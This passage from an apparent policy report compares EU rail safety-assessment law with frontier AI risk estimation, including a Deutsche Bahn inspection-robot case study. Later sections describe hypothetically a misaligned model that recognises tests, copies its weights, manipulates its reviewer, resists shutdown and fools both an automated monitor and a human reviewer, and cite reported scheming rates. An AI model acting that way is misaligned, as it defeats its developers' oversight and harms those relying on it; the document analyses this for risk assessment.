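If the errors are independent, all four inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme. If the logarithm of each input also follows a bell curve, with a factor of three either way as its 95% range, the 95% range for the product is a factor of nine either way, from about $3.3 million to $270 million. But Jackson and colleagues warn that the usual assumption of independence is rarely justified. An AI that is better than expected at one stage of an attack will probably be better at the others too, which widens the range towards the full 6,561-fold spread.

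Whether this matters depends on the criterion:

| Maximum acceptable damage per year | Position of the full range | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | Entirely below the limit | The modelled risk is acceptable |
| $100 million | On both sides of the limit | The estimate can't settle the matter |
| $100,000 | Entirely above the limit | The developer needs more safety measures |

A very uncertain estimate can therefore satisfy the accuracy condition if its whole range lies on one side of the limit, while a precise one can fail if it is close to the limit. With a limit of $40 million, the best guess of $30 million is acceptable, but raising each input by just 10% takes it to $44 million. Crossing the limit hardly changes the requirements if it only means a slightly stricter filter, but it changes them completely if it means withholding the model instead of releasing it. Developers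 could reduce this problem by tightening safeguards in small steps rather than at a single threshold.

The first row of the table needs a qualification. Jackson and colleagues note that many current methods in effect produce lower bounds on risk, because they cover only some of the ways harm could occur. Such an estimate can show that a risk is too high, since adding the missing scenarios would only raise it. To show that the total risk is low enough, the developer also needs a separate argument that the missing scenarios add little.

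Estimates are more reliable for comparing safety measures than for measuring total risk. In the formula, halving attackers' probability of success halves the expected damage whatever the other inputs are, provided attackers don't respond by trying more often. Two risk models can give very different totals and still rank safeguards in the same order. Jackson and colleagues think this agreement may matter more for decisions than absolute accuracy. Under the rail method, it would help a developer choose measures, but not decide when it had enough of them.

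### Why a rate per operating hour fits poorly

Targets such as the harmonised design targets work for a relay because its operating conditions change little from one hour to the next and nobody is trying to make it fail.

An attacker looks for the conditions in which a safeguard fails. Suppose a filter misses one in 10,000 harmful requests when testers choose the wording at random. An attacker who tries 10,000 such wordings has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. They can then reuse and share that wording, and the filter may fail every time. The test result was correct for random wordings, but the failure rate it gave does not apply when attackers are persistent.

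Hours are also an awkward unit for software that runs as thousands of copies at once. The number of copies depends mainly on the model's popularity, and a single conversation with the wrong person could matter more than a million ordinary ones.

A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would in service. Participants in the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues raised this concern about evaluation data. Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests and behaves perfectly in all of them. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the 3/T bound would seem to support a failure rate below one in 1,000. But only 30 of those tests show how the model behaves in real use, and the developer wouldn't know which. For 30 tests without a failure, the bound is one in ten.

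Rates still make sense for accidents in ordinary use, such as an agent deleting the wrong files. Developers can count these accidents per task, observe the model in service and often repeat the conditions. But the rate for one version may not hold for the next, and the rate can quickly go out of date if customers start using the model for different things.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

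Rail law requires the criterion for acceptable risk to come from outside the company, but EU law sets no numerical limit on the risk from a frontier model, so developers set their own.

Developers have mostly avoided putting numbers on risk. Stelling and colleagues scored one developer's framework 4% on setting a risk tolerance, because it relied on words such as "appropriate" and "acceptable" and had no acceptance criterion for misalignment. They want each company to state the most risk it will accept, ideally as a probability combined with a severity, such as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage.

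According to Jackson and colleagues, California's Senate Bill 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of events that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But it sets no limit on how likely such an event may be.

Older industries have both parts. Murray and colleagues note that in aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours. For industrial sites, Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed in 2001 that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people should count as intolerable if the accident was likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years, or a 0.02% chance per year.

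In the 2025 survey, the assumed advance in virology raised the median risk by 1.2 percentage points. That is 60 times the British limit, for an event with at least 2,000 times as many deaths, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The British limit applies to a single industrial site, whereas the survey covers the whole world and every AI model with the capability. Someone would have to divide a limit for AI among the developers, as signalling engineers divide a permitted failure rate among devices, and the number of developers keeps changing. People would also still disagree about whether the risk is acceptable, because at least a quarter of the forecasts in the second survey were below the British limit of 0.02% and at least a quarter were far above it.

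Supporters of numerical limits argue, with good reason, that numbers make companies easier to hold accountable. A company that promises to avoid "severe" harm can always say it kept its promise. If it predicts a tenfold increase in damage and none appears, outsiders can see that its model was wrong. Murray and colleagues also think numbers would let regulators compare AI with better-understood dangers.

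The main objection is that nobody can yet measure the risk well enough to enforce a limit. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung suggested a compromise in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). Developers would define risk limits and use them to help set capability thresholds, but would base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds because these are easier to test. This is sensible for now, but a mistake in translating risk limits into capability thresholds would affect every later decision, and the Active Site experiment suggests that such mistakes can be large.

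A second objection concerns the worst outcomes. Feakins and colleagues observe that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear infinite, and multiplying it by a probability would not help anyone decide. They point to the British principle of reducing risk until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This principle does not require a single number, but somebody still has to judge what is disproportionate, and a developer in a commercial race may judge this differently from the people exposed to the risk.

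Letting the developer set the criterion is especially risky when the estimates are this uncertain. With a 6,561-fold range, a company that wants to release a model can get a result below almost any limit without being dishonest, because each input it chooses may be reasonable by itself. An outside criterion would at least stop the company from adjusting the limit too.

### What the EU AI Code accepts as an estimate

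Measure 3.3 of the EU AI Code requires developers to model each systemic risk, starting from the scenarios they have written and using methods that are at least state of the art. Measure 3.4 then requires them to estimate the probability and severity of the harm. Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what the state of the art in risk modelling is, so an assessor would struggle to reject a method for falling short of it.

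The European Commission accepts both quantitative and purely qualitative risk estimates. An estimate can be a probability distribution, a matrix with percentages and euros, a matrix with the entries "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", or a single score such as "moderate".

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that general risk management standards also recognise qualitative measures, depending on the context and purpose. Rail law does too, so allowing them here isn't unusually lax. A well-argued estimate of "unlikely" may reflect the evidence more accurately than a figure with two decimal places.

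The larger difference is that the Code has no direct counterpart to the rail method's accuracy condition. It instead requires developers to include a safety margin and report the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. For example, a developer could write that its risk is acceptable only if attackers remain unable to get past a particular filter. The AI Office would then know where the argument is fragile. Under the rail method, the developer would have to show that a minor change in that assumption would leave the requirements much the same.

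Qualitative scores can hide this kind of fragility. If "moderate" allows release and "high" doesn't, the result depends on the boundary between them. An assessor can check that boundary only if the developer has defined the words beforehand, for example by saying that "unlikely" means less than once in 100 years. Broad numerical bands, each covering a factor of ten or more, are a reasonable compromise, since most small changes in the inputs leave the estimate in the same band.

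### Safety cases as qualitative estimation

A safety case might be a better qualitative estimate than a one-word score. In a safety case, a company argues step by step that its system is safe enough for a particular use, and backs each step with evidence. British nuclear regulation introduced the idea formally in 1965, and other industries, including railways, later adopted it.

In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues, and Marie Buhl and colleagues, argued for using safety cases for frontier AI because the method had worked in other dangerous industries and would make developers explain why their evidence supports release. A developer can argue, for instance, that its model cannot cause a catastrophe, or that the controls around it would prevent one even if the model tried to cause it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their frameworks, and the UK's AI Security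 Institute has published sketches of what they could look like.

The inability argument fits the accuracy condition well. If a model fails at even the simplest parts of a dangerous task, its contribution to the risk is close to zero under almost any assumption about attackers, so nobody needs a precise figure. The argument weakens as models improve, and for the strongest models the developer has to argue from controls instead. The case then depends mainly on how well the controls work, and assessing that brings back most of the difficulties of numerical estimation.

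An argument also becomes less certain as it depends on more claims. Murray and colleagues point out that high confidence in the main claim requires extremely high confidence in every claim beneath it. If a case depends on 20 independent claims and the developer is 99% sure of each, it can be only about 82% sure that all of them are true. To be 99% sure that all of them are true, it would need to be about 99.95% sure of each. Several separate arguments for the same conclusion would help, but only if they don't share a weakness.

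Feakins and colleagues, safety engineers and a lawyer at the University of York, support safety cases for AI but argued in 2026 that frontier researchers had used the term without following enough of the method. In established industries, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. Frontier safety cases mostly justify deploying a model that developers have already built. In effect, the developer argues that the model is safe because tests found no serious problem. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests are only part of the evidence.

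They also found weaknesses in the arguments. One published sketch offers evidence that a model poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, but no argument that this evidence is sufficient. The danger is that such a document only confirms a decision somebody has already made, which engineers call "paper safety". Railways have the same problem with assessments that companies write at the end of a project.

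The criticism is fair, but it doesn't rule out the approach. Some of the criticised work briefly discusses earlier stages of development, and a developer can start its safety case before training begins. The critics' own example of how this might look covers two hazards, deception by the model and help with weapons of mass destruction, and sets out controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. It is a template built from published research, so it doesn't show that the argument would succeed for any actual model.

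The European Commission defines risk estimation as combining how often a harm might occur with how severe it would be, so a safety case would have to include estimates of both to count as explicit estimation under rail law. Jackson and colleagues therefore see safety cases and risk models as complementary, with the risk model supplying estimates and the safety case explaining why they justify a decision.

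The safety case would also need a criterion from outside the company. Feakins and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research reported cutting the risk of scheming, where a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. A developer could use this large reduction as evidence that its training works, but an assessor would still need to know what rate is low enough for the intended use. No law or recognised standard specifies that rate.

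## How Deutsche Bahn took a machine-learning system through the three routes

Deutsche Bahn has had to work out how reliable a machine-learning system must be at inspecting trains, a much narrower job than a frontier model's. Each time one of Germany's high-speed trains has run a set distance, qualified staff check it for damage to the outer shell and the bogies, the frames that carry the wheels. The work is slow, and the fleet is growing by an average of three new trains a month, according to Railvolution's *E-Check* (2023). DB Fernverkehr, the company's long-distance division, so wants a robot to photograph the underside of each train and software to find defects in the pictures.

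The project, ARGO, is part of an EU research programme on rail maintenance. The European standard for maintenance plans refers to Regulation 402/2013 for risk management, so the team considered each of the three routes. Walter and Hegemann (2024) describe the results in *Safety Considerations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Train Maintenance*. Both work for Deutsche Bahn, so this is the proposer's account, not an assessor's.

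### What the robot looks for

The first prototype had five cameras, one on an arm that could turn and tilt, and staff steered it with a tablet. By late 2024 the team had tried it in several workshops and was working on a version that would drive and take pictures by itself.

Conventional image processing can usually detect parts with the wrong dimensions. Cracks, dents, tears and discoloration are harder to find, and because almost all inspection pictures show sound parts, the team couldn't collect enough examples of damage to train a network. One solution is anomaly detection, in which a network learns to compress and rebuild pictures of sound parts. It rebuilds unfamiliar things badly, so the difference between the original and the rebuilt picture serves as an anomaly score. A torn electrical connection, for example, gets a high score. Someone still has to decide which score should trigger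 an alarm. If the threshold is too low, dirt will trigger it, and if it is too high, the software will miss cracks.

How much evidence the system needs depends on who makes the final decision. Joly (2024), in *Common Framework Orientations*, sets out five grades for inspection robots in the programme:

| Grade | Who decides | What the safety case must show |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not a safety matter, such as graffiti | Little, apart from limits on what the robot may film |
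| 1 | A person, using the robot's pictures | Decisions are at least as good as before |
| 2 | A person, with extra information from the software | Staff don't rely on the software too much |
| 3 | The machine in clear cases, a person in the rest | The threshold for calling in a person is safe |
| 4 | The machine alone | It does the job at least as well as a human expert |

Joly expected the underbody robot to reach grade 2 within the programme and grades 3 and 4 only afterwards. Much of the evidence that Walter and Hegemann discuss is for these later stages, when there might be no inspector to catch a defect that the system misses.

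### Codes for the program but not for the model

The team looked for codes of practice separately for the ordinary software and for the trained model.

For the software, Deutsche Bahn first considered ISO 13849-1, a standard for machine control systems, but found it not specific enough for such a complex project. It then chose EN 50716, the rail software standard. DB Fernverkehr's safety department considered ARGO comparable to signalling and on-board equipment, though it is neither, reasoning that regular inspection acts like a sensor that checks the train's safety-relevant parts at fixed distances. The supplier must meet every requirement that is mandatory at the relevant safety integrity level and justify leaving out any that is highly recommended. An independent assessor checks the result.

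The argument is reasonable, but it covers only conventional code, and EN 50716 advises against machine learning for safety functions. For the model, a research institute examined general AI rulebooks and those for cars, medicine, aviation and rail. Many were still drafts, and the published ones covered only parts of the task. The AI Act had too little technical detail to help. The team hadn't settled whether ARGO would count as high-risk under the Act, but this mattered little because ARGO's safety requirements already included those the Act sets for providers of high-risk systems.

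### No machine with the right record

Walter and Hegemann knew of no long-established system that had replaced people in inspecting train shells and bogies. The closest systems assisted human inspectors. A Finnish scanner uses cameras and lasers to find loose bolts, leaks and broken springs, and a Swiss train films the track for rail defects. Neither had proved reliable enough to replace manual inspection entirely.

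Deutsche Bahn may eventually produce a candidate reference system itself. Savenkova and Stolchnev report in *DB Cargo expands technical wagon inspection procedures* that its freight company has begun testing a system of underfloor cameras and microphones at a marshalling yard in Munich. The cameras photograph axles, brakes and wheelsets as wagons roll past. Even if the system built up a good record, its interfaces would differ from ARGO's, because ARGO moves its cameras around a parked train.

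### Safety requirements instead of a number

The remaining route was explicit risk estimation. Experts from inside and outside the railway identified hazards and rated them using the risk categories in the rail standard EN 50126-1. The team sorted the unacceptable AI-related hazards into twelve groups, including image quality, labelling, testing and monitoring.

For each group, the team drew a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a way of setting out a safety argument. At the top is a broad goal, which branches into narrower goals and finally into specific measures that somebody can check. For ARGO, the top goal might be that the software recognises torn cables. This requires pictures that show every cable and are sharp enough to reveal a tear, and a model trained on correctly labelled examples. One measure at the bottom might be to have two qualified inspectors label the same pictures. The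 supplier must show that it has carried out all the measures before the railway can use the system.

This is explicit estimation only in a loose sense. The experts rated the original risks, but carrying out every measure doesn't by itself show how often the finished system would miss a crack. An assessor would still need a reason to believe that the measures together make the risk acceptable, and critics found that frontier safety cases lacked this too. The trees do make the task more manageable, because an assessor can reject one measure, such as labelling that was done carelessly, without judging the whole network at once.

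### Staff and machine on the same trains

The best evidence on the remaining risk would come from a planned trial that the team calls a shadow experiment. Staff and ARGO would inspect the same trains for a fixed period under defined conditions, and the team would compare how often each misses a defect. The benchmark is the French "at least as good" principle.

Walter and Hegemann present the trial as part of explicit estimation, but it closely resembles the reference-system route, with the human inspector as the reference. Other researchers propose using the train driver in a similar way. The railway has no proven machine to compare with ARGO, but it has decades of experience with inspectors.

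Nobody knows exactly how reliable the inspectors are. Earlier German research estimated human error in rail work from the type of task and the worker's load, but it is of limited use for maintenance. The trial also needs a separate way to establish which defects are present, because a defect that both the inspectors and the machine miss won't appear in either set of results.

The team also hasn't settled whether a defect the machine misses can be offset by one that people miss. Suppose the trains in the trial have 100 defects:

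| | Machine finds | Machine misses |
|---|---|---|
| Staff find | 84 | 6 |
| Staff miss | 8 | 2 |

The machine finds 92 defects and the staff find 90, so replacing the staff would leave fewer defects on the trains. The remaining defects could be more dangerous, though, if the six that only the staff found were cracked brake parts and the eight that only the machine found were scratched panels. Walter and Hegemann mention one possible rule, under which better detection in one function could offset worse detection in another only if both have the same safety integrity level, but they leave the method to future research.

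Such a rule would help with severity but not with repeated misses. Suppose each inspector independently misses 10% of cracks. The chance that three in a row miss the same crack is 0.1<sup>3</sup>, or one in 1,000. A machine that misses 8% of cracks because of their shape may miss the same ones on every visit. It would miss fewer cracks than an inspector in a single inspection but could leave far more undetected after three. A fair trial would need to follow defects over several inspections, or at least check whether the cracks the machine misses have something in common.

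In the example, staff and machine together find 98 defects. This is a good argument for staying at grade 2, if staff search as carefully as before. If they start looking only where the software raises an alarm, most of the benefit disappears.

### Why the number of tests grows so fast

ARGO has to work in different light, on clean and dirty parts, and on different types of train. The team borrowed a term from self-driving cars, the operational design domain, for the conditions in which a system is designed to work. If there are N conditions, and the first has n<sub>1</sub> possible values, the second n<sub>2</sub> and so on, the number of combinations is

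n<sub>1</sub> × n<sub>2</sub> × … × n<sub>N</sub>

Ten conditions with four values each give 4<sup>10</sup>, or about a million combinations. Twenty give about 1.1 trillion.

Walter and Hegemann propose to run some tests in simulation and to reduce the total with pairwise testing, in which every combination of two values appears in at least one test. For three conditions with two values each, this takes four tests instead of eight:

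| Test | Light | Surface | Moisture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bright | Clean | Dry |
| 2 | Bright | Dirty | Wet |
| 3 | Dim | Clean | Wet |
| 4 | Dim | Dirty | Dry |

The number of tests avoided grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten conditions with four values each have over a million combinations, but a few dozen tests are enough to cover every pair of values. The justification for testing only pairs is that, in case studies of software, many failures came from a single condition or a combination of two.

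The four tests never include a part that is dirty, wet and in dim light, which may be when a leak is hardest to see. Pairwise testing also suits ordinary programs better than neural networks. A program that handles a pair of conditions correctly once will often do so again, but a network can find one crack and miss a slightly different one in the same light. Pairwise testing can help the team choose the conditions, but the team still needs many pictures for each. By the same statistics as for service records, the system would have to find about 300 defects without missing any to support a miss rate below 1%. If one inspection in 50 finds a serious defect, collecting that many would take about 15,000 inspections.

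### Making up for rare defects

Real damage is scarce, so the team wants to create examples. It can generate pictures with AI, edit existing ones, attach foreign objects to a train or deliberately damage parts. Staff and image-comparison software would then check how closely the results resemble real defects.

The team also has to keep the training and test pictures separate. If the same generator makes both, the network may learn to recognise the generator's quirks instead of cracks. It would then perform badly in the workshop despite doing well in the test. Walter and Hegemann therefore recommend different techniques for the two sets.

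Qualified maintenance staff would label the pictures, because most people recruited online couldn't judge whether a brake part is sound. Labellers could also choose "uncertain", so that nobody has to guess. To check that they agree with each other, the team could use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the observed share of agreement and p<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance. Suppose two inspectors each mark 20 of 1,000 pictures as defective, and only ten pictures are marked by both. They agree on 98% of the pictures, but chance alone would give about 96% agreement, so kappa is only about 0.49. The inspectors disagree about half the defects each has marked, and a network trained on their labels would learn from that inconsistency.

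### The French authority's questions

The French rail safety authority, EPSF, has described what it would want to know before authorising such systems. In *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications*, Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues start from the premise that correct code isn't enough to make a learned system safe. They think accuracy is difficult to prove formally with current methods, and they expect safety demonstrations to rely partly on statistics.

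They also warn that keeping a person in charge doesn't remove the problem. If the software wrongly reports nothing, the person has no alarm to question. ARGO could face this problem even at a grade where staff make the final decision, if staff had stopped examining pictures without alarms.

EPSF authorises whole vehicles and fixed installations, so it wouldn't approve a learned component separately. Boucault and colleagues give the example of a camera system that classifies what lies ahead of a train. The train brakes for a person, an animal, a tree or a rock, but if the system detects smoke, the train accelerates to the permitted limit to get away from a possible fire. Mistaking a tree for a rock is harmless because the train brakes either way, but mistaking a person for smoke could be fatal. The safety case therefore needs to show how accurately the system makes the distinctions that change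 what the train does, because an overall accuracy score could hide a dangerous error.

The authority derives four requirements from this approach:

- The developer must demonstrate a level of accuracy for a defined area of use, such as certain speeds and weather.
- Someone must monitor the accuracy in service, because a tinted windscreen or a new design of signal could reduce it.
- Investigators must be able to reproduce what the system did after an accident.
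- Operators need the skills and tools to question its output.

These largely match ARGO's groups of requirements, though both leave difficult questions open. For instance, Boucault and colleagues ask how to prove that training data represent the real world, and whether a system must stop learning before it enters service. It is encouraging that a railway and a regulator want similar evidence, but this doesn't show that anyone can supply it.

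*Towards AI trustworthiness assessment framework for railway applications*, by Ladj and Boussif (2025), extends the rail process further, to qualities such as fairness and explainability. They point out that the railway standard EN 50126 already uses one process for safety, reliability and availability by adapting the definition of risk. Like Deutsche Bahn, they keep the existing process and add to it. The broader definition of risk would be useful for a system that makes decisions about people, though fairness hardly matters for photographs of brake discs.

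### ARGO since the white paper

*Definition of Use Cases, including Innovation, Business Assessment, KPIs definition and roadmap* (Villalmanzo Resusta, Borinato and colleagues, May 2025) still described ARGO as a helper for maintenance crews. ARGO's possible tasks included checking that important parts are present, measuring brake pads and discs, and spotting leaks. Field tests in Italy, Germany and the Netherlands were scheduled for December 2025.

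The partners have also tried to make their work reusable. *Safety in the use of mobile robotics in the track area* (2026), a newsletter from the EU's rail research body, Europe's Rail, reports that they had compiled just over 100 risks from maintenance robots, including wrong inspection results that mislead staff. A shared list could save later projects some work and might one day contribute to a code of practice, but in January 2026 the partners hadn't yet agreed on its format.

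By late 2026, Europe's Rail's *FP3-IAM4Rail project* had presented ARGO in a video without giving detection rates or mentioning a safety approval. Trenitalia, the Italian train operator, patented a robot of the same name with the university Scuola Sant'Anna, outside the programme. A spin-off now sells that robot, according to Scuola Sant'Anna's *Predictive maintenance*, so the sale of an ARGO robot would not necessarily mean that Deutsche Bahn's system had passed its safety assessment. Nobody appears to have published results from the shadow experiment.

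Other robots in the programme have made more visible progress on easier tasks. In Sweden in 2025, a robot called VIDAR found every defect that testers had set up on a test track. That is a good demonstration but weak evidence of reliability. If there were ten defects, a robot that normally misses a quarter would still have about a 6% chance of finding them all. Another robot, PRIME, measures the distance between the rails by itself but stops before each level crossing and waits for a person to let it continue. Its designers have left the hardest decision to a human, which greatly reduces what they have to prove about the machine.

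### What carries over to a frontier model

ARGO's method applies to frontier models better than its evidence does. A frontier developer could apply ordinary software standards to the code around a model and use an argument tree for the model itself. The warnings about training and test data apply directly, since a language model that has seen the test questions can also score too well. For a hosted model, the developer could realistically meet EPSF's demand for reproducibility by storing the exact version, the inputs and any random choices made while generating the answer. Reproducing an answer is much harder once anyone can download the weights and run a modified copy.

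The shadow experiment could work for a narrow service built on a frontier model. Suppose a hospital wants the model to sort referral letters by urgency. Staff and the model could sort the same letters for six months, and specialists could examine the cases where the two disagree. The hospital would face Deutsche Bahn's question about offsetting errors, but it could count the errors.

No such baseline exists for the flagship model behind that service. Nobody employs staff to answer every question the public might ask, and there is no accepted human error rate for helping a stranger design a pathogen. Pairwise testing would also help less, because it can't cover conditions that nobody thought to list, and attackers look for those conditions.

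Joly's grades may be the most useful part to copy. A developer could first let an AI agent propose changes to a company's network, then let it make the clear-cut changes itself, and only later let it work without approval, with new evidence at each stage. This would take time. Joly warns that developers can't reuse one version's safety documents unchanged for a modified version, and the research programme behind ARGO was due to run for four years. Frontier developers often replace a model within months, before a trial like Deutsche Bahn's could collect enough failures to compare.

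## Combining the routes and checking the result

Deutsche Bahn used a software standard for its inspection robot's conventional code and a risk estimate for the trained model. Rail law provides for such combinations by letting the proposer pick a route for each hazard and add another if the first doesn't fully cover it.

### Passing a hazard from one route to another

If a route covers only part of a hazard, the proposer keeps the measures it already has and uses another route for the rest. The European Commission spread the rules for this across Annex I:

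| What has gone wrong | What the proposer does | Point |
|---|---|---|
| The new system departs from a code of practice | Shows that its own solution is at least as safe | 2.3.6 |
| The code can't make the risk acceptable | Adds measures by comparison or estimation | 2.3.7 |
| The new system differs from the reference system | Shows equal safety through another reference system, a code or an estimate | 2.4.4 |
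| The proposer can't show equal safety | Adds measures for the differences, using a code or an estimate | 2.4.5 |
| Neither a code nor a reference system covers the hazard | Estimates the risk | 2.5.1 |
| The estimated risk is too high | Adds measures until the risk is acceptable | 2.5.2 |

Estimation is the last route, so a proposer whose estimate is too high has to change the system. Annex I doesn't expressly stop the proposer from going back and citing an older crossing with the same risk. But an assessor would have good reason to ask why the older crossing's clean record should outweigh an estimate that the risk is too high.

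Under point 2.1.5, the proposer also has to check that it uses the routes consistently. The regulation doesn't define "consistently", but relying on two assumptions that can't both be true would clearly fail the check. For example, the maintenance standard for the barriers might assume that technicians switch off the power before work, while the estimate for the obstacle detector assumes that it never loses power. Each argument could be sound by itself, but the crossing would have no working detector during repairs.

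The hazard record makes such conflicts easier to find, because it also has to state each hazard's origin and the chosen route. The proposer can assign measures to other organisations if they agree, but only for things those organisations are responsible for and can control. If the parties can't agree, the proposer has to find a solution.

### A hazard record for an invented model

Suppose a developer wants to release a new flagship model on its own servers. Its predecessor has been on sale for six months. The new model is much better at hacking, scores about the same on tests of persuasion and can work for days as an agent inside a customer's systems. Four rows of its hazard record might look like this:

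| Hazard | Route tried first | Condition that holds or fails | Fallback | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | Code of practice: the EU AI Code's security measures | Relevance holds for criminals who copy the weights from storage, but not for hostile states, insiders or the model itself | Estimation for the other attackers | How likely a state is to try, and whether the sandboxes will hold |
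| Harmful manipulation of many people | Comparison with the predecessor | The functions are similar, but the predecessor isn't proven in use | Estimation | How many people the same campaign would sway without the model |
| Large-scale cyberattack | Comparison with the predecessor | The functions aren't similar, because the new model can write attacks that the old one couldn't | Estimation, counting filters and account checks | What level of risk is acceptable, since no law sets a limit |
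| Loss of control over an agent | Estimation | The accuracy condition fails, because the model may behave differently when it recognises a test | More measures, such as human approval and fewer permissions, then a new estimate | Whether the measures work against a model that tries to defeat them |

Theft is the only row where the developer can stop analysing part of the risk. An assessor who accepts the encryption and access rules as adequate protection against ordinary criminals doesn't need to know how many of those criminals there are.

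The two models score alike in the manipulation row, but the comparison also relies on the predecessor's service record, which is useful only if somebody notices the failures. A railway will soon hear about a barrier that stays up when a train is coming, whereas a voter who changes their mind after a month of friendly messages may never learn that a model wrote the messages. Six months without complaints is therefore weak evidence that the predecessor was safe.

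For cyberattacks, the developer has to decide who controls the hazard. It can make its own staff responsible for the filters. It may also want to rely on hospitals installing security updates within a week, but it has no authority over hospitals and they have not agreed to do this. It could include prompt updates only as an assumption, and the estimate would have to allow for hospitals that take much longer.

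### One cause behind several hazards

The same misaligned model could cause all four hazards. It might copy its own weights, manipulate the engineer who reviews its work, break into other networks and resist being shut down.

Suppose the developer estimates that each of the four hazards has a one in 1,000 chance of occurring in a given year. If the hazards are independent, the chance that all four occur in the same year is one in a trillion. If they all result from the same fault in the model, it could be as high as one in 1,000. The four figures in the hazard record and the expected number of events would be the same in both cases. But four disasters at once could do more harm than four in different years, because the people who would deal with one would be busy with the others.

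A common cause can also defeat several safety measures at once. Suppose an automated monitor misses one in 100 of the harmful actions an agent attempts, and a human reviewer misses one in 100 of those that get past the monitor. One action in 10,000 then gets past both. Now suppose that in one attempt out of 200 the model knows how to fool both of them. The share that gets through rises to

0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0051

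or about one in 196, which is 51 times as high. The developer could test the monitor and the reviewer separately for a long time without discovering this.

Rail law offers some protection because, depending on the criterion, the proposer may have to judge its estimated risks together. However, under point 2.5.2, the total includes only the hazards that the proposer has estimated. If the developer has used a code of practice to accept the risk of criminals stealing the weights, that risk is left out of the total, even though a misaligned model could help the criminals by leaking a password.

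The assessor is a better safeguard, because its accreditation or recognition covers checking that the risk management is consistent overall and that the system is safely integrated into the whole railway. The hazard record could also help, because if the developer listed "misaligned model" as an origin in all four rows, the assessor would see at once that the rows were connected. A fault tree would show which safety measures the same fault could defeat.

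Some developers already assess this common cause separately. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, treats misalignment in high-stakes settings as a threat in its own right before assessing particular pathways to harm. Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities, and that they are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about. It supports the second claim partly with its experience of earlier models, which is close to an argument from a reference system.

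This structure suits a common cause better than four separate rows. It also makes every pathway depend on the same few claims, and Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A developer that changes its overall rating for misalignment, as Anthropic did in August, should therefore reassess every hazard that a misaligned model could cause.

### Who checks a railway's assessment

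The proposer usually appoints its own assessment body, as early in the process as is appropriate. The assessor may be an outside firm, an independent part of the proposer's own organisation or, for some changes, the national safety authority. It normally needs accreditation or official recognition, which requires it to show independence and competence in both risk analysis and the relevant part of the railway. The body that recognises an assessor must keep checking that the assessor meets the criteria.

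The assessor must understand the change thoroughly before judging it. It examines the processes the proposer used to manage safety and quality, unless another body has already certified them, and checks whether the proposer followed them in practice. It also judges the results, including the evidence that the system meets its safety requirements. The proposer must give the assessor access to all the necessary evidence. The assessor then reports the scope and limits of its work, any breaches of the regulation, its recommendations and its conclusions.

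Under point 2.1.4, the assessor may not impose a route, but it can conclude that the proposer has applied its chosen route badly. Suppose the estimate for the obstacle detector at the level crossing ignores snow. The assessor can't insist on a comparison with another crossing, but it can report that the method doesn't reflect all the conditions in which the detector will operate.

Under Article 15, the proposer decides whether and how to take the assessor's conclusions into account, but it must justify and document any disagreement. It then signs the declaration that the risks are controlled to an acceptable level. If the detector later misses a car in the snow, investigators will have the assessor's warning and the proposer's reasons for rejecting it.

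The national safety authority supervises how companies apply the method, but it must demonstrate a substantial safety risk before it can demand more work on a particular change. This protects proposers from endless requests, though the authority may sometimes need the extra analysis to demonstrate the risk.

An earlier assessment can be recognised only if it covers the same use and has equivalent acceptance criteria, and both conditions would be hard to meet for AI. A hospital that wanted a model to manage its appointments couldn't rely on an assessment of the same model as a public chat service, because the model would have different functions and users. Even two assessments of the same service might not be interchangeable if each developer or country set its own limit for acceptable risk.

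### What outside evaluators did in 2026

Under the EU AI Code, independent external evaluators must test a new model for systemic risks, unless the model counts as similarly safe to an earlier one or the developer searched early and found no one qualified. In the second case, the developer must take the extra uncertainty into account. The Code doesn't require the evaluators to judge whether the developer has thought of every scenario or set a sensible limit for acceptable risk.

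The nonprofit METR has done work closer to a rail assessor's. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. In May, METR (2026) reviewed how Anthropic's February risk report dealt with automated AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR thought a survey on the use of Anthropic's models provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions.

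METR's access to information improved over the autumn. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, it relied mainly on scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, all provided by Anthropic. It also ran a few of its own tests over ten business days. Anthropic could edit the summary, but METR approved the final text. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review but did neither.

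METR's investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research went much deeper. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic provided free access to its models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal data on training. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

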